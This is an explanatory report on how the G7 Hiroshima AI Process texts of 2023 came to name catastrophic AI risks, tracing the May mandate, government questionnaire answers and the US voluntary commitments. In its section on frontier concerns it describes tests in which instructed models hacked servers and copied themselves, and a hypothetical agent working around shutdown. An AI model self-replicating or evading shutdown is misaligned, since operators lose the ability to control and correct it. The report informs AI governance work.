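# Frontier and catastrophic risks in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process texts

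## The two G7 texts of October 2023 and where they name catastrophic risks

The Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process, its work on advanced artificial intelligence, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. The best-known products of the process are two texts that the G7 leaders released on 30 October 2023. The shorter one, *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* (the Guiding Principles), sets out eleven principles over five pages. The longer one, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (or simply the Code of Conduct), keeps the eleven headings almost word for word and adds more detailed actions under most of them.

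Both texts address organizations that build "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The Code of Conduct, unlike the Guiding Principles, contains a short list of risks that developers should consider when they test such systems. Some of these risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, concern harm on a very large scale.

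### What the G7 is, and why its texts bind nobody

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* describes it as an informal forum whose decisions have no legal force but considerable political weight, because of the size of its members. It has no secretariat or permanent structures, as the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains. The presidency passes to another member each year, and that member sets the priorities.

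The G7 cannot legislate. Its Code of Conduct offers developers "voluntary guidance", provides for no penalties, and leaves each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented both texts alongside the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation and would be binding law. *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that the Code could still matter because companies might treat it as a standard of good governance, private contracts might refer to it, and courts might consider it in liability cases.

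Because the G7 has no staff, it relies on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Both October texts build on AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019, and the OECD secretariat wrote the process's background report in the summer of 2023. When the ministers met by video for an hour that September, the only outside organizations they invited were the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international public-private partnership, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

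In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the Code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a questionnaire that organizations answer about their own practices. Like the Code, it is voluntary. It opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round.

### From May to December 2023

- 20 May: The leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told their ministers in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023) to set up a working group on generative AI.
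- 21 July: Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, outside the G7.
- July and August: The OECD compiled its report on the risks and opportunities that G7 members considered most pressing.
- 7 September: The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) welcomed that report, published ten draft principles and promised a code of conduct.
- 13 October: The European Commission opened a public survey on a newer draft of the principles, which it published as *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*.
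- 30 October: The G7 (2023) issued the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct as attachments to a leaders' statement.
- 1 and 2 November: The United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, joined online.
- 1 December: The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which bundles the OECD report, the principles, the Code and a set of joint projects.

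The October survey bears on how the texts came to differ because it covered only the draft principles. According to the law firm Covington, it ran until 20 October, and the G7 planned to compile the code of conduct afterwards. Respondents were therefore commenting on the principles, not on the Code that now contains the list of risks.

The G7 ministers had ten draft principles in September, and the leaders published eleven in October. The additional principle concerns training data, personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had said in September they would continue to consider. Nothing about weapons or runaway systems was added between the two versions.

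### Four frontier concerns

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The British summit used the term, and it appears in neither G7 text, but it is a useful label for four concerns that people usually mean by catastrophic risk from AI, which is the risk of harm such as mass casualties or the failure of critical systems.

CBRN misuse is the use of an AI system to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For example, someone with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen and get instructions good enough to follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

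Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers. An AI system with this ability might find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that locks the hospital's patient records. Of the four concerns, this one had the most evidence from real use by early 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers with links to states were using AI in their operations. They also report that in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

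Self-replication means that a model makes working copies of itself on other computers without an instruction from the people responsible for it. If a model starts running a copy of itself on a second server, switching off the first no longer stops it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed in tests that models anyone can download can break into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of themselves. The models were instructed to do this, so the tests show that they have the ability, not that they are inclined to use it. The paper notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR all treat this ability as a key ingredient of loss of control.

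Loss of control is the broadest of the four. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For example, an agent that manages a utility's computers might keep working around every attempt to shut it down until the operators have no method left. Self-replication is one way this could happen, but a system could also escape correction without copying itself.

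Bias and disinformation can occur without a frontier model. A biased system treats some groups of people worse than others, as when a hiring tool marks down qualified women because past hires were mostly men. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive, such as a fake recording of a candidate before an election. CSIS lists discriminatory hiring algorithms and misinformation on social media among the harms that had drawn governments' attention before the foundation-model boom of 2023. The damage also tends to build up over many cases, which leaves time to notice and correct it. A single pathogen release might leave no such time, which is the main reason to test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone can use it.

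Specialists now sort the risks along roughly this line. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their safety report to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes initiatives to draw "red lines" around capabilities that need preventive safeguards. These include self-replication, cyberattacks and help with weapons, but not bias. The boundary is useful, but disinformation is harder to place because the 2026 safety report still has a section on influence and manipulation.

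### Reading the two texts side by side

Early press coverage conflated the two documents. Information Age's 2023 article *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* said that both contained specific examples pointing to doomsday scenarios, but its quotations about self-replication and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks all come from the Code of Conduct. The Guiding Principles contain no such examples.

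| Concern | Guiding Principles | Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Absent | Action 1 |
| Offensive cyber capability | Absent | Action 1 |
| Self-replication | Absent | Action 1 |
| Loss of control | Absent | Absent |
| Bias | Principle 11, on training data | Actions 1, 3, 8 and 11 |
| Disinformation | Absent | Actions 1 and 8 |

Principle 1 and Action 1 have the same heading, on identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life. Both ask for internal testing and independent external testing, by methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Both then ask developers to keep a record of datasets and decisions. Principle 1 ends there, but Action 1 goes on to ask for technical documentation, tests in secure environments at several points, and attention, "as appropriate", to seven kinds of risk. The list includes CBRN risks,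 offensive cyber capabilities and self-replication alongside bias, disinformation and privacy.

The G7 wrote the Guiding Principles in such general terms that they name hardly any specific risks, whether everyday or catastrophic. The word "disinformation" does not appear, although Principle 7 asks for watermarks and similar techniques that help people recognize AI-generated content. Bias appears once, in Principle 11, as something that good management of training data should reduce. The preamble asks organizations to respect fairness and non-discrimination, alongside the rule of law and due process.

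Readers who already worry about frontier risks will recognize some of the wording in the principles. The closest match to those concerns is in Principle 4, where the G7 asks organizations to share information on "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and on attempts to get around safeguards. A new model that turned out to be good at designing toxins would have an unintended dangerous capability, and the phrase is hard to read as being about bias.

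The other passages are weaker evidence. External testing under Principle 1 would catch unreliable or unfair models as well as dangerous ones. Principle 6 covers the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It reduces the risk of misuse, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But companies also have commercial reasons to guard their weights, and in the matching part of the Code the G7 compares the protection it wants with that for "valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". In the preamble, the G7 declares it unacceptable to develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, which could include a biological attack but could equally mean recruitment videos.

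Officials described the difference similarly. The European Commission's summary of the eleven principles, published the same day, mentions misuse, vulnerabilities, incident reporting, cybersecurity and labels for AI-generated content, but none of the four frontier concerns. In a 2024 article, the Government of Japan explained that the drafters had kept both texts somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree on them, but that the Code was more detailed. It gave the Code's examples of risks as the first illustration of that detail. Matsuo Yutaka, who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, called it "a great achievement" to have included some specificity. His remark suggests that the specificity could have been left out, though he was speaking of the Code's detail in general and not of weapons or self-replication.

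The difference also affects who is supposed to act on the list. In December 2023 the G7 ministers extended the eleven principles to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, as far as each principle is relevant to them, and added a twelfth on responsible use. The twelfth gives disinformation as an example of a risk that people should learn about, but the four frontier concerns are still missing from the principles. The Code of Conduct, which includes them, remained a text for developers. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) welcomed both documents but asked developers to commit only to the Code.

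The Code mentions CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replication only under Action 1. Action 8, on research priorities, lists democratic values, human rights, children, intellectual property, privacy, bias, disinformation and the climate, but not weapons or self-replication. Action 3, on what developers should publish about their systems, gives bias, discrimination, privacy and fairness as examples of risks to safety and society.

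The two texts alone are not enough to establish whether concern about frontier safety drove the Hiroshima process. Seven governments and the EU put their names to a document that asks companies to consider whether a model might copy itself or help someone build a weapon, and governments do not usually sign such sentences by accident. But the negotiators may have included these risks because they were worried about them, or because one of them brought existing wording and nobody objected. The answer depends on what the leaders had asked for in May, where the wording came from, and whether the G7 did anything about these risks after naming them.

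## What G7 governments first asked for: the May 2023 mandate and the OECD questionnaire

When the G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, they suggested five topics for it. None was about weapons, cyberattacks or control over AI systems. The leaders took the list almost unchanged from their digital ministers, who had met three weeks earlier in Takasaki, Japan.

### From Takasaki to Hiroshima

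The ministers met on 29 and 30 April, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their agenda covered AI, cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies and digital competition. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers opposed the misuse of AI against democracy, free speech and human rights. They wanted AI rules to be "risk-based", but did not specify which risks.

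They wrote one paragraph about generative AI, in which they planned further G7 discussions that "could include" governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They also wanted to keep "promoting safety and trust" as the technology developed, but gave no example of an unsafe system.

The ministers began by condemning Russia's war against Ukraine, and they treated disinformation as one of the foreign threats to democratic institutions. They already planned to collect existing practices for countering it and present them at a United Nations forum in Kyoto that autumn. A ministry that put disinformation at the top of its list in 2023 may therefore have been thinking of hostile states as well as chatbots that produce false information.

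The leaders strengthened this link on 20 May. The ministers had written of disinformation "including foreign information manipulation", but the leaders put foreign information manipulation ahead of disinformation. In the same communiqué, they condemned Russia for using information manipulation to win support for the war. They left the other four topics unchanged. The leaders wanted the new working group to hold its discussions by the end of the year, with help from the OECD and GPAI. They did not ask for principles or a code of conduct.

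The May 2023 communiqué addressed weapons separately from AI. In the passage on disarmament, which did not mention AI, the leaders backed the conventions against biological and chemical weapons and welcomed export controls that keep pace with "rapid technological developments". Under trade, they called for export controls to stop "malicious actors" from misusing microelectronics and cyber surveillance systems, and assigned this work to their trade ministers. The G7 governments had thus given weapons and dangerous technology to different officials from those who would discuss generative AI.

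The choice of officials reinforced the split. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), an account of that year's AI diplomacy, explains that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications formed the working group on 30 May from the national representatives who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. The group met on 31 May and 5 July.

Privacy was not among the five topics, but the G7 data protection authorities (2023) raised it in a joint statement on generative AI in June. They asked what legal authority developers have to process personal information, particularly children's, in training data, users' conversations and model outputs.

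### The expert roundtable of 31 May

On the day the working group first met, the OECD held an online roundtable for experts as part of the task the leaders had given it. One of the three co-chairs was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. The others were Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Fourteen more experts contributed, including a policy manager at Meta, academics and people from civil society groups. The OECD's summary, *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023), lists the participants but does not attribute remarks to them, so readers cannot tell which points came from Russell.

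The first question for the group was how governments might arrange the "controlled release" of high-impact generative models, in which a developer lets selected outsiders examine a model before everyone can use it. The experts suggested regulators, researchers, advocacy groups and auditors for this role. They also suggested borrowing from health care, where official standards specify what evidence the makers of digital health tools can use to show that their products work. Under a similar standard for AI, developers would have to show that a model is effective and that they have reduced its harms, instead of leaving outsiders to prove that it is dangerous.

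The experts also discussed two practical obstacles:

- Outsiders often have access only through an API, an interface through which they send requests to a model and receive its answers. Without access to the model itself or information about its data, they cannot evaluate it properly.
- Powerful models were already in circulation through deliberate releases, leaks and open-source projects. A release rule would come too late for these, so some participants wanted rules for the applications that companies build on top of models.

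Much of this would suit a system for detecting models with dangerous abilities, but the participants mostly had other harms in mind. They debated how accurate a model's answers must be, how poorly models perform in languages other than English, and how to limit hate speech and disinformation. One proposal was to punish organized disinformation more severely when people produce it with generative AI. The day's other two questions concerned experiments in regulation and how AI compares with human abilities. Discussion of the second soon turned to jobs and wages.

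The clearest concern about frontier risks appears in the written contributions. The OECD summary includes a proposal that regulators require developers to evaluate their systems for "dangerous capabilities and alignment", meaning whether a system pursues the goals its makers intend. The rationale was that a general-purpose model may acquire dangerous capabilities unplanned, so developers should look for them early, during training. Voluntary compliance was considered insufficient because the possible harm was too great to trust developers to assess the risks properly before putting products on the market. The proposal did not specify which capabilities were dangerous. Other written contributions, however, warned regulators not to let AI "panic" displace flexible rules.

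The OECD therefore already had a proposal for dangerous-capability testing several months before the G7 finished its Code of Conduct. The proposal is evidence of what one or more experts recommended, not of what the governments wanted. The G7 later asked for tests too, but it did not adopt the proposal's main recommendation, that they be compulsory.

According to 上河辺, GPAI, the other organization in the leaders' mandate, published a report in July proposing that developers demonstrate a reliable way to detect what a foundation model produces before releasing it. Anyone could then check whether a given text or image came from the model. This would help against fake videos and forged articles, but not against a model that gives someone correct instructions for making a toxin, because the information itself is dangerous.

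### What the governments answered

The best evidence of the governments' own priorities is a questionnaire that Japan sent to the G7 members in June 2023. The OECD analyzed the answers in the second chapter of its background report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. According to its abstract, the report takes early stock of opportunities and challenges to help the G7 find common policy priorities.

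上河辺 reports that all the respondents named disinformation, and the manipulation of opinion that comes with it, as a risk of generative AI. Most also named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. No other risk appears in that account. The group consists of seven governments and the EU, so "all" means at most eight answers, and one or two different replies could have changed the order of the risks below disinformation.

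Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told parliament's ethics committee on 25 October 2023 that disinformation worried the ministers most and that privacy came third (openparliament.ca, 2023). His longer account to the industry committee that autumn, also on openparliament.ca, put copyright second and added bias and discrimination after privacy. A privacy commissioner has an obvious reason to mention that privacy ranked in the top three, but his ranking agrees with the Japanese account.

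The G7 digital ministers published their own summary of the report on 7 September. Their examples of shared concerns included transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and, last, "security and safety". They also listed benefits, including higher productivity, better health care and help with the climate crisis.

The order of the items in this sentence does not show that security and safety came last among the governments' worries. Transparency comes first, but neither Dufresne nor the Japanese account places it among the leading answers, and disinformation, which every respondent named, comes second. The ministers added "amongst others", and the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), a summary of the meeting, also presents the items as examples. Dufresne's testimony is better evidence of how the governments ranked their concerns, and it does not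 mention security or safety.

The table compares the leaders' suggested topics with the reported answers and the ministers' summary. The middle column combines the accounts of 上河辺 and Dufresne.

| Concern | Leaders' suggested topics, May | Reported answers, summer | Ministers' examples, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Yes | All respondents; first | Second |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Most respondents; second | Third |
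| Privacy | No | Most respondents; third | Fourth |
| Bias or fairness | No | After the top three | Fifth |
| Transparency | Yes | Not mentioned | First |
| Security and safety | No | Not mentioned | Last |
| CBRN misuse, offensive cyber capability, self-replication, loss of control | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

"Security and safety" is the only entry that could include the four frontier concerns, but the phrase is too broad to show that anyone had them in mind. A government could have ticked such a box because it feared AI-designed pathogens or because it worried that a chatbot would leak medical records. The OECD filed its roundtable under "Robustness, security and safety", although the participants mostly discussed accuracy, disinformation and jobs. When the data protection authorities wrote about security in June, they meant safeguards against attacks in the context of personal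 data.

The governments also proposed to act together on disinformation. In September the ministers planned joint projects with international organizations. As an example, they gave research into telling AI-made false content apart from other material, which they said G7 members had proposed in the OECD report. They gave no comparable example for weapons or hacking. This is stronger evidence of the members' priorities than the order of a list, because it shows what they were ready to work on.

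### How far the questionnaire can be trusted on frontier risks

The answers are good evidence that disinformation was the governments' main shared worry about generative AI in mid-2023, but for several reasons they are weaker evidence that the governments were unconcerned about catastrophic risk.

The questionnaire was about generative AI, which people at the time mostly knew as a tool for producing text and images. Officials considering such a tool would naturally think of fake news, copied artwork and personal data in the training set. They might have answered differently if Japan had asked about the most capable models of the next few years, or about AI and national security.

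The leaders' topics may also have shaped the answers. The G7 ministers described the OECD report as a stocktaking "based on priorities highlighted in the G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué". Two of those priorities, disinformation and intellectual property, ranked highest in the answers. Privacy and bias came next although they were not among the leaders' five topics, so the respondents were not simply repeating the mandate. But the same paragraph of the communiqué had included privacy and fairness among the values that should guide digital policy, so every concern in the September summary had some precedent there.

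The meaning of the answers also depends on how the questions were asked. If respondents had to choose from a fixed list of risks that included neither weapons nor loss of control, no government could have ranked those risks highly. If they could write in any risk, the absence of weapons from the leading answers would be much stronger evidence of their priorities. Even then, the respondents were digital ministries, and the leaders had placed biological weapons and export controls with other parts of government. A defense ministry might have answered quite differently.

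Finally, the OECD calls the results a "snapshot in time", indicative of trends in the first half of 2023. Governments were still forming their views of the technology, so a ranking from June is a poor guide to what they thought in October.

These doubts weaken any conclusion drawn from the lack of any mention of weapons, but they do not show that governments were concerned about them. Nothing in the Takasaki declaration, the leaders' mandate or the reported answers suggests that the G7 started the Hiroshima process because it feared mass casualties or runaway systems. The governments started it because a new kind of software was spreading quickly, and the harms they could already picture were false content, copyright disputes and the misuse of personal data.

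In May the leaders had asked for discussions about generative AI. By September the ministers were writing more broadly about "advanced AI systems", with foundation models and generative AI as the main cases. That wording covers what a model can do as well as what it can write or draw. The ministers had also moved beyond discussion. Alongside the ten draft principles, they called a code of conduct for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society", although the leaders had not asked for one. The American commitments of 21 July came between the leaders' request and the ministers' statement.

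## How the American commitments of July 2023 became G7 text

On 21 July 2023, while the OECD was compiling its report on the G7 governments' concerns, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Each of the eight has a counterpart among the ten draft principles that the G7 ministers published on 7 September. The American text also listed things to test for, such as self-replication and help with weapons. That list is missing from the September principles, the October draft and the final Guiding Principles. It first appeared in a published G7 text in the Code of Conduct.

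### What the seven companies promised

The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of their promises, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has two commitments on safety, two on security and four on trust:

1. Test models, using both staff and outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns.
2. Share information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
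3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognize AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish what models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
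8. Build frontier AI systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The frontier concerns are mostly in the first commitment, where the White House specified what the tests should cover. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier for people to develop, acquire or use weapons.
- Cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The White House added that these could also help defenders, so a company might want to keep them in a product.
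- The effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including any ability to control physical equipment.
- The capacity of models to copy themselves.
- Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Disinformation, the main worry of the G7 governments that summer, is not among the five.

Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of the existing frontier. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in its annotated copy of the announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that the commitments did not cover GPT-4 or anything weaker, and apparently did not cover specialized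 systems either. The companies therefore promised to look for weapons-related abilities only in future models.

Fist nevertheless considered the agreement meaningful, because the seven companies included most of the organizations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models. Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, saw a "gaping hole" in the companies' commitment on releasing model weights. They had agreed to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks, which still allowed them to publish a powerful model for anyone to modify. Safeguards that a company adds after testing are of little use if people who download the model can remove them. Meta had released Llama 2 that same week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

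The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House described them as a first step toward binding obligations. It also promised to work with allies on a "strong international code of conduct" for AI.

### Why weapons and hacking were already on the list

By July 2023, researchers had some experimental evidence for these concerns. Caleb Withers of CNAS described an experiment in which researchers reversed the aim of a generative AI tool for discovering medicines, and it found thousands of potential chemical weapons, some previously unknown. In another, a system powered by GPT-4 planned and carried out complex scientific experiments, including some that involved synthesizing chemical weapons. Withers also noted that leading labs had trained models on the vast amount of code available online, and that the resulting skills could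 help automate the search for vulnerabilities.

These were demonstrations rather than attacks, and designing a toxic molecule on a computer is much easier than producing and using it. Withers argued for testing on the grounds that nobody had a straightforward way to discover everything dangerous that such models could do. Michael Depp, a colleague at CNAS, said that AI was being added to biological and cyber threats that already existed. Testers would need experts from those fields but could also build on the work those experts had already done.

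Senior officials made the same connection in public. In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, the US secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, warned that AI could spread "the knowledge to make a bioweapon or conduct a cyber attack". The law firm Akin Gump's *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI* (2023) dates their article to 24 July, three days after the White House announcement. The secretaries mentioned false information, bias and repression first, so weapons were one of several worries and not the main one.

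The companies had also raised security themselves. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. According to the announcement that CNAS annotated, the White House then held another meeting, on cybersecurity threats and best practices, at the companies' request. This suggests that the government was not forcing an unfamiliar subject on the industry, though it does not show who suggested the five test areas.

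The G7 questionnaire and the American commitments differ partly because they addressed different questions. Japan wanted to know which risks of generative AI the governments considered most pressing, while the White House was deciding what developers should test for. Someone could reasonably answer "disinformation" to the first question and "weapons" to the second. False content spreads on social media and during elections, so a developer's laboratory tests can reveal only part of the problem. Such tests can show much more directly whether a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

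### How the G7 became the route

An international code could also have come from outside the G7. On 31 May, the day the Hiroshima working group first met, the European Commission's vice president Margrethe Vestager announced a different plan after a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reports that she expected a draft code of conduct within weeks, to provide safeguards until new laws were ready. She hoped that Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India would join, according to the IET's *Voluntary AI ethics code could come within weeks, EU chief says*. Blinken wanted voluntary codes to be open to all like-minded countries.

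Information Age's *EU/US global AI code of conduct 'within weeks'* reports that Vestager mentioned watermarking and external audits in a tweet as possible elements of the proposed code. Neither is specific to weapons, although auditors could test whether a model helps people make them. The Star's report says some policymakers and people in the industry were comparing AI's risks to pandemics or nuclear war, but it does not attribute the comparison to Vestager.

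In its July announcement, the White House listed 20 countries it had already consulted on the commitments, including the other six G7 members. The governments that later negotiated the Code had therefore heard about the American text before its publication, and some may have influenced it. The White House also presented the commitments as support for Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process.

Blinken and Raimondo wrote more directly that, over the coming weeks, the United States would work through the Hiroshima process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". They described the commitments as a starting point for limiting "near-term risks". They discussed "longer-term AI risks" separately, and in the next sentence looked forward to the British summit. The division was loose, but it suggests that they did not see the G7 code mainly as an answer to runaway AI. The code could still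 cover bioweapons and cyberattacks, because those dangers did not depend on a distant future system.

On 6 October, Deutsch and Nardelli (2023), in *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits*, reported that the United States had been pushing the other members to adopt the July commitments. The Bloomberg reporters had seen a draft with eleven guidelines. They also described a dispute over enforcement, in which the EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the code, while the United States opposed any oversight, according to people familiar with the private talks.

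Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, later explained the American preference for voluntary rules to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (*U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition*, 2024). He argued that voluntary commitments were quick and would not constrain innovation, which mattered because the United States was in a race with its adversaries. He wanted businesses around the world to support the commitments, which would then become the basis of "codes and frameworks for governments".

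### Following each commitment through the drafts

The table traces the eight commitments through the ten elements that the G7 ministers published in September, the draft released in October as the G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, and finally the Guiding Principles. The numbers in the last three columns match because the G7 kept the September order.

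| White House commitment, July | Ministers' element, September | Draft principle, October | Final principle, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns | 1. Take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment | 1. Reduce risks throughout a system's life, with internal and external testing | 1. "Trustworthiness" replaces "robustness" as an aim of testing |
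| 2. Share information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to evade safeguards | 4. Share information responsibly | 4. Dangerous capabilities and evasion return; incident reports added | 4. Evaluation reports added |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6. Invest in security controls | 6. Weights return; physical security added | 6. Datasets added |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2. Find and reduce vulnerabilities after deployment | 2. Reports by outsiders return; incidents and misuse added | 2. Monitoring to match the level of risk |
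| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 7. Details of watermarks and checking tools return | 7. Only "where technically feasible" |
| 6. Publish capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 3. Nearly the same words | 3. Transparency reports return | 3. Accountability added as a purpose |
| 7. Research societal risks | 8. Research societal, environmental and safety risks | 8. "Security" replaces "environmental" | 8. Little change |
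| 8. Use frontier AI for society's greatest challenges | 9. Use advanced AI for the world's greatest challenges | 9. Digital literacy and responsible stewardship added | 9. Little change |
| No separate commitment | 5. Disclose risk management plans and policies | 5. "Risk-based approach" added | 5. Risk processes "where feasible" |
| Shared standards, within commitment 2 | 10. Advance technical standards | 10. Watermarking standards mentioned | 10. Little change |
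| No separate commitment | Ministers still considering data protection and copyright | 11. Controls and audits for training data | 11. Data quality, personal data and intellectual property |

Some of the G7's wording is too close to the American commitments for coincidence. The companies had promised to report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the G7 kept this phrase, apart from a comma, in all three of its lists. Similar headings alone would be weak evidence of copying, because anyone writing rules for AI developers in 2023 would probably have thought of testing, security and transparency.

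The October draft gives stronger evidence that the G7 text drew on the American commitments. In September the ministers had reduced each commitment to a single line, and the October drafters restored details from the American document. They asked for transparency reports on "all new significant" releases, tools to show whether a company's own system had created a piece of content, and watermarks that include "an identifier of the service or model that created the content". Two groups of drafters who each thought of watermarks would be unlikely to describe their contents in the same words. The wording could not have come from the September list, which has none of these details.

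Two other passages that might look like the G7's own contributions also come from the American text. Principle 4 refers to "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities," the strongest hint of concern about frontier risks in the Guiding Principles. This phrase adapts "dangerous or emergent capabilities" from the second White House commitment. The Code's comparison of model weights with valuable intellectual property and trade secrets comes from the third commitment.

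The ministers cut much more from the testing commitment. The White House had asked for tests covering misuse, societal risks and threats to national security, and had named "bio" and "cyber" as examples. In September the ministers kept "societal risks" and asked for unspecified "safety measures", but left out national security, biology and cyber. They also dropped the word "frontier". Where the companies had promised in the eighth commitment to develop "frontier AI systems" for society's greatest challenges, the ministers wrote "advanced AI systems".

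The ministers were summarizing, so they would have left out examples whatever they thought of them.

Not all of the G7 text came from the Americans. It repeatedly uses "placing on the market" or "placement on the market", a standard term of EU product law that is missing from the White House text. The think-tank report of Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, states in passing that the G7 developed both documents "based on EU and US drafts". It does not describe the contents of those drafts, but the legal vocabulary supports the claim. The EU may well have contributed Principle 5, on disclosing risk management policies, since a "risk-based approach" is also central to its AI Act. But the G7 ministers had already asked for risk-based rules in April, so the phrase is weak evidence by itself.

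### What changed between the October draft and the final principles

Most differences between the two versions are small, but two bear on frontier risk. The G7's October draft offered guidance on "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI". The final principles covered "the most advanced AI systems", including "the most advanced" foundation models.

The narrower scope is closer to the American one, but the G7 did not adopt the American limit. It named no models, set no threshold of computing power or ability, and did not restrict the principles to models stronger than those already released. A developer could therefore hardly have argued in October 2023 that the principles did not cover GPT-4. The G7 may have narrowed the scope to concentrate on the models most likely to have dangerous abilities, or to spare smaller developers the work.

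The second difference is in Principle 11. The draft asked developers to commit to safeguards on the use of personal data, copyrighted material and "other data which could result in harmful model capabilities". This was the closest the principles ever came to a specific measure against CBRN misuse. A developer could, for example, keep detailed methods for growing dangerous pathogens out of the training data so the model never learned them. The draft went further here than the White House commitments, which contain no such measure.

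In the final principle, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their data to reduce "harmful biases". The principle does not mention harmful capabilities. The matching passage of the Code also concerns bias.

The whole principle changed at the same time, so this may not have been a decision to replace a frontier risk with an everyday one. The heading had been about "data input controls and audits", and the audits were dropped. Developers "should commit" to safeguards in the draft, but "are encouraged" to take measures in the final text. The detailed sentence on personal data and copyright was also cut, although both subjects moved into the heading. Somebody evidently wanted weaker obligations on training data in general, and the reference to harmful capabilities may have been removed as part of that change, without anyone objecting to it in particular.

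Other edits also gave developers more room. The duty to watermark now applied only "where technically feasible", and the processes for evaluating and reducing risks over a system's life applied "where feasible". The G7 also cut the draft preamble's objection to systems "used to commit human rights violations or abuses" but kept the reference to terrorism.

A few changes, however, expanded what developers were expected to do. They were now to share evaluation reports, which might include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and to protect datasets as well as model weights.

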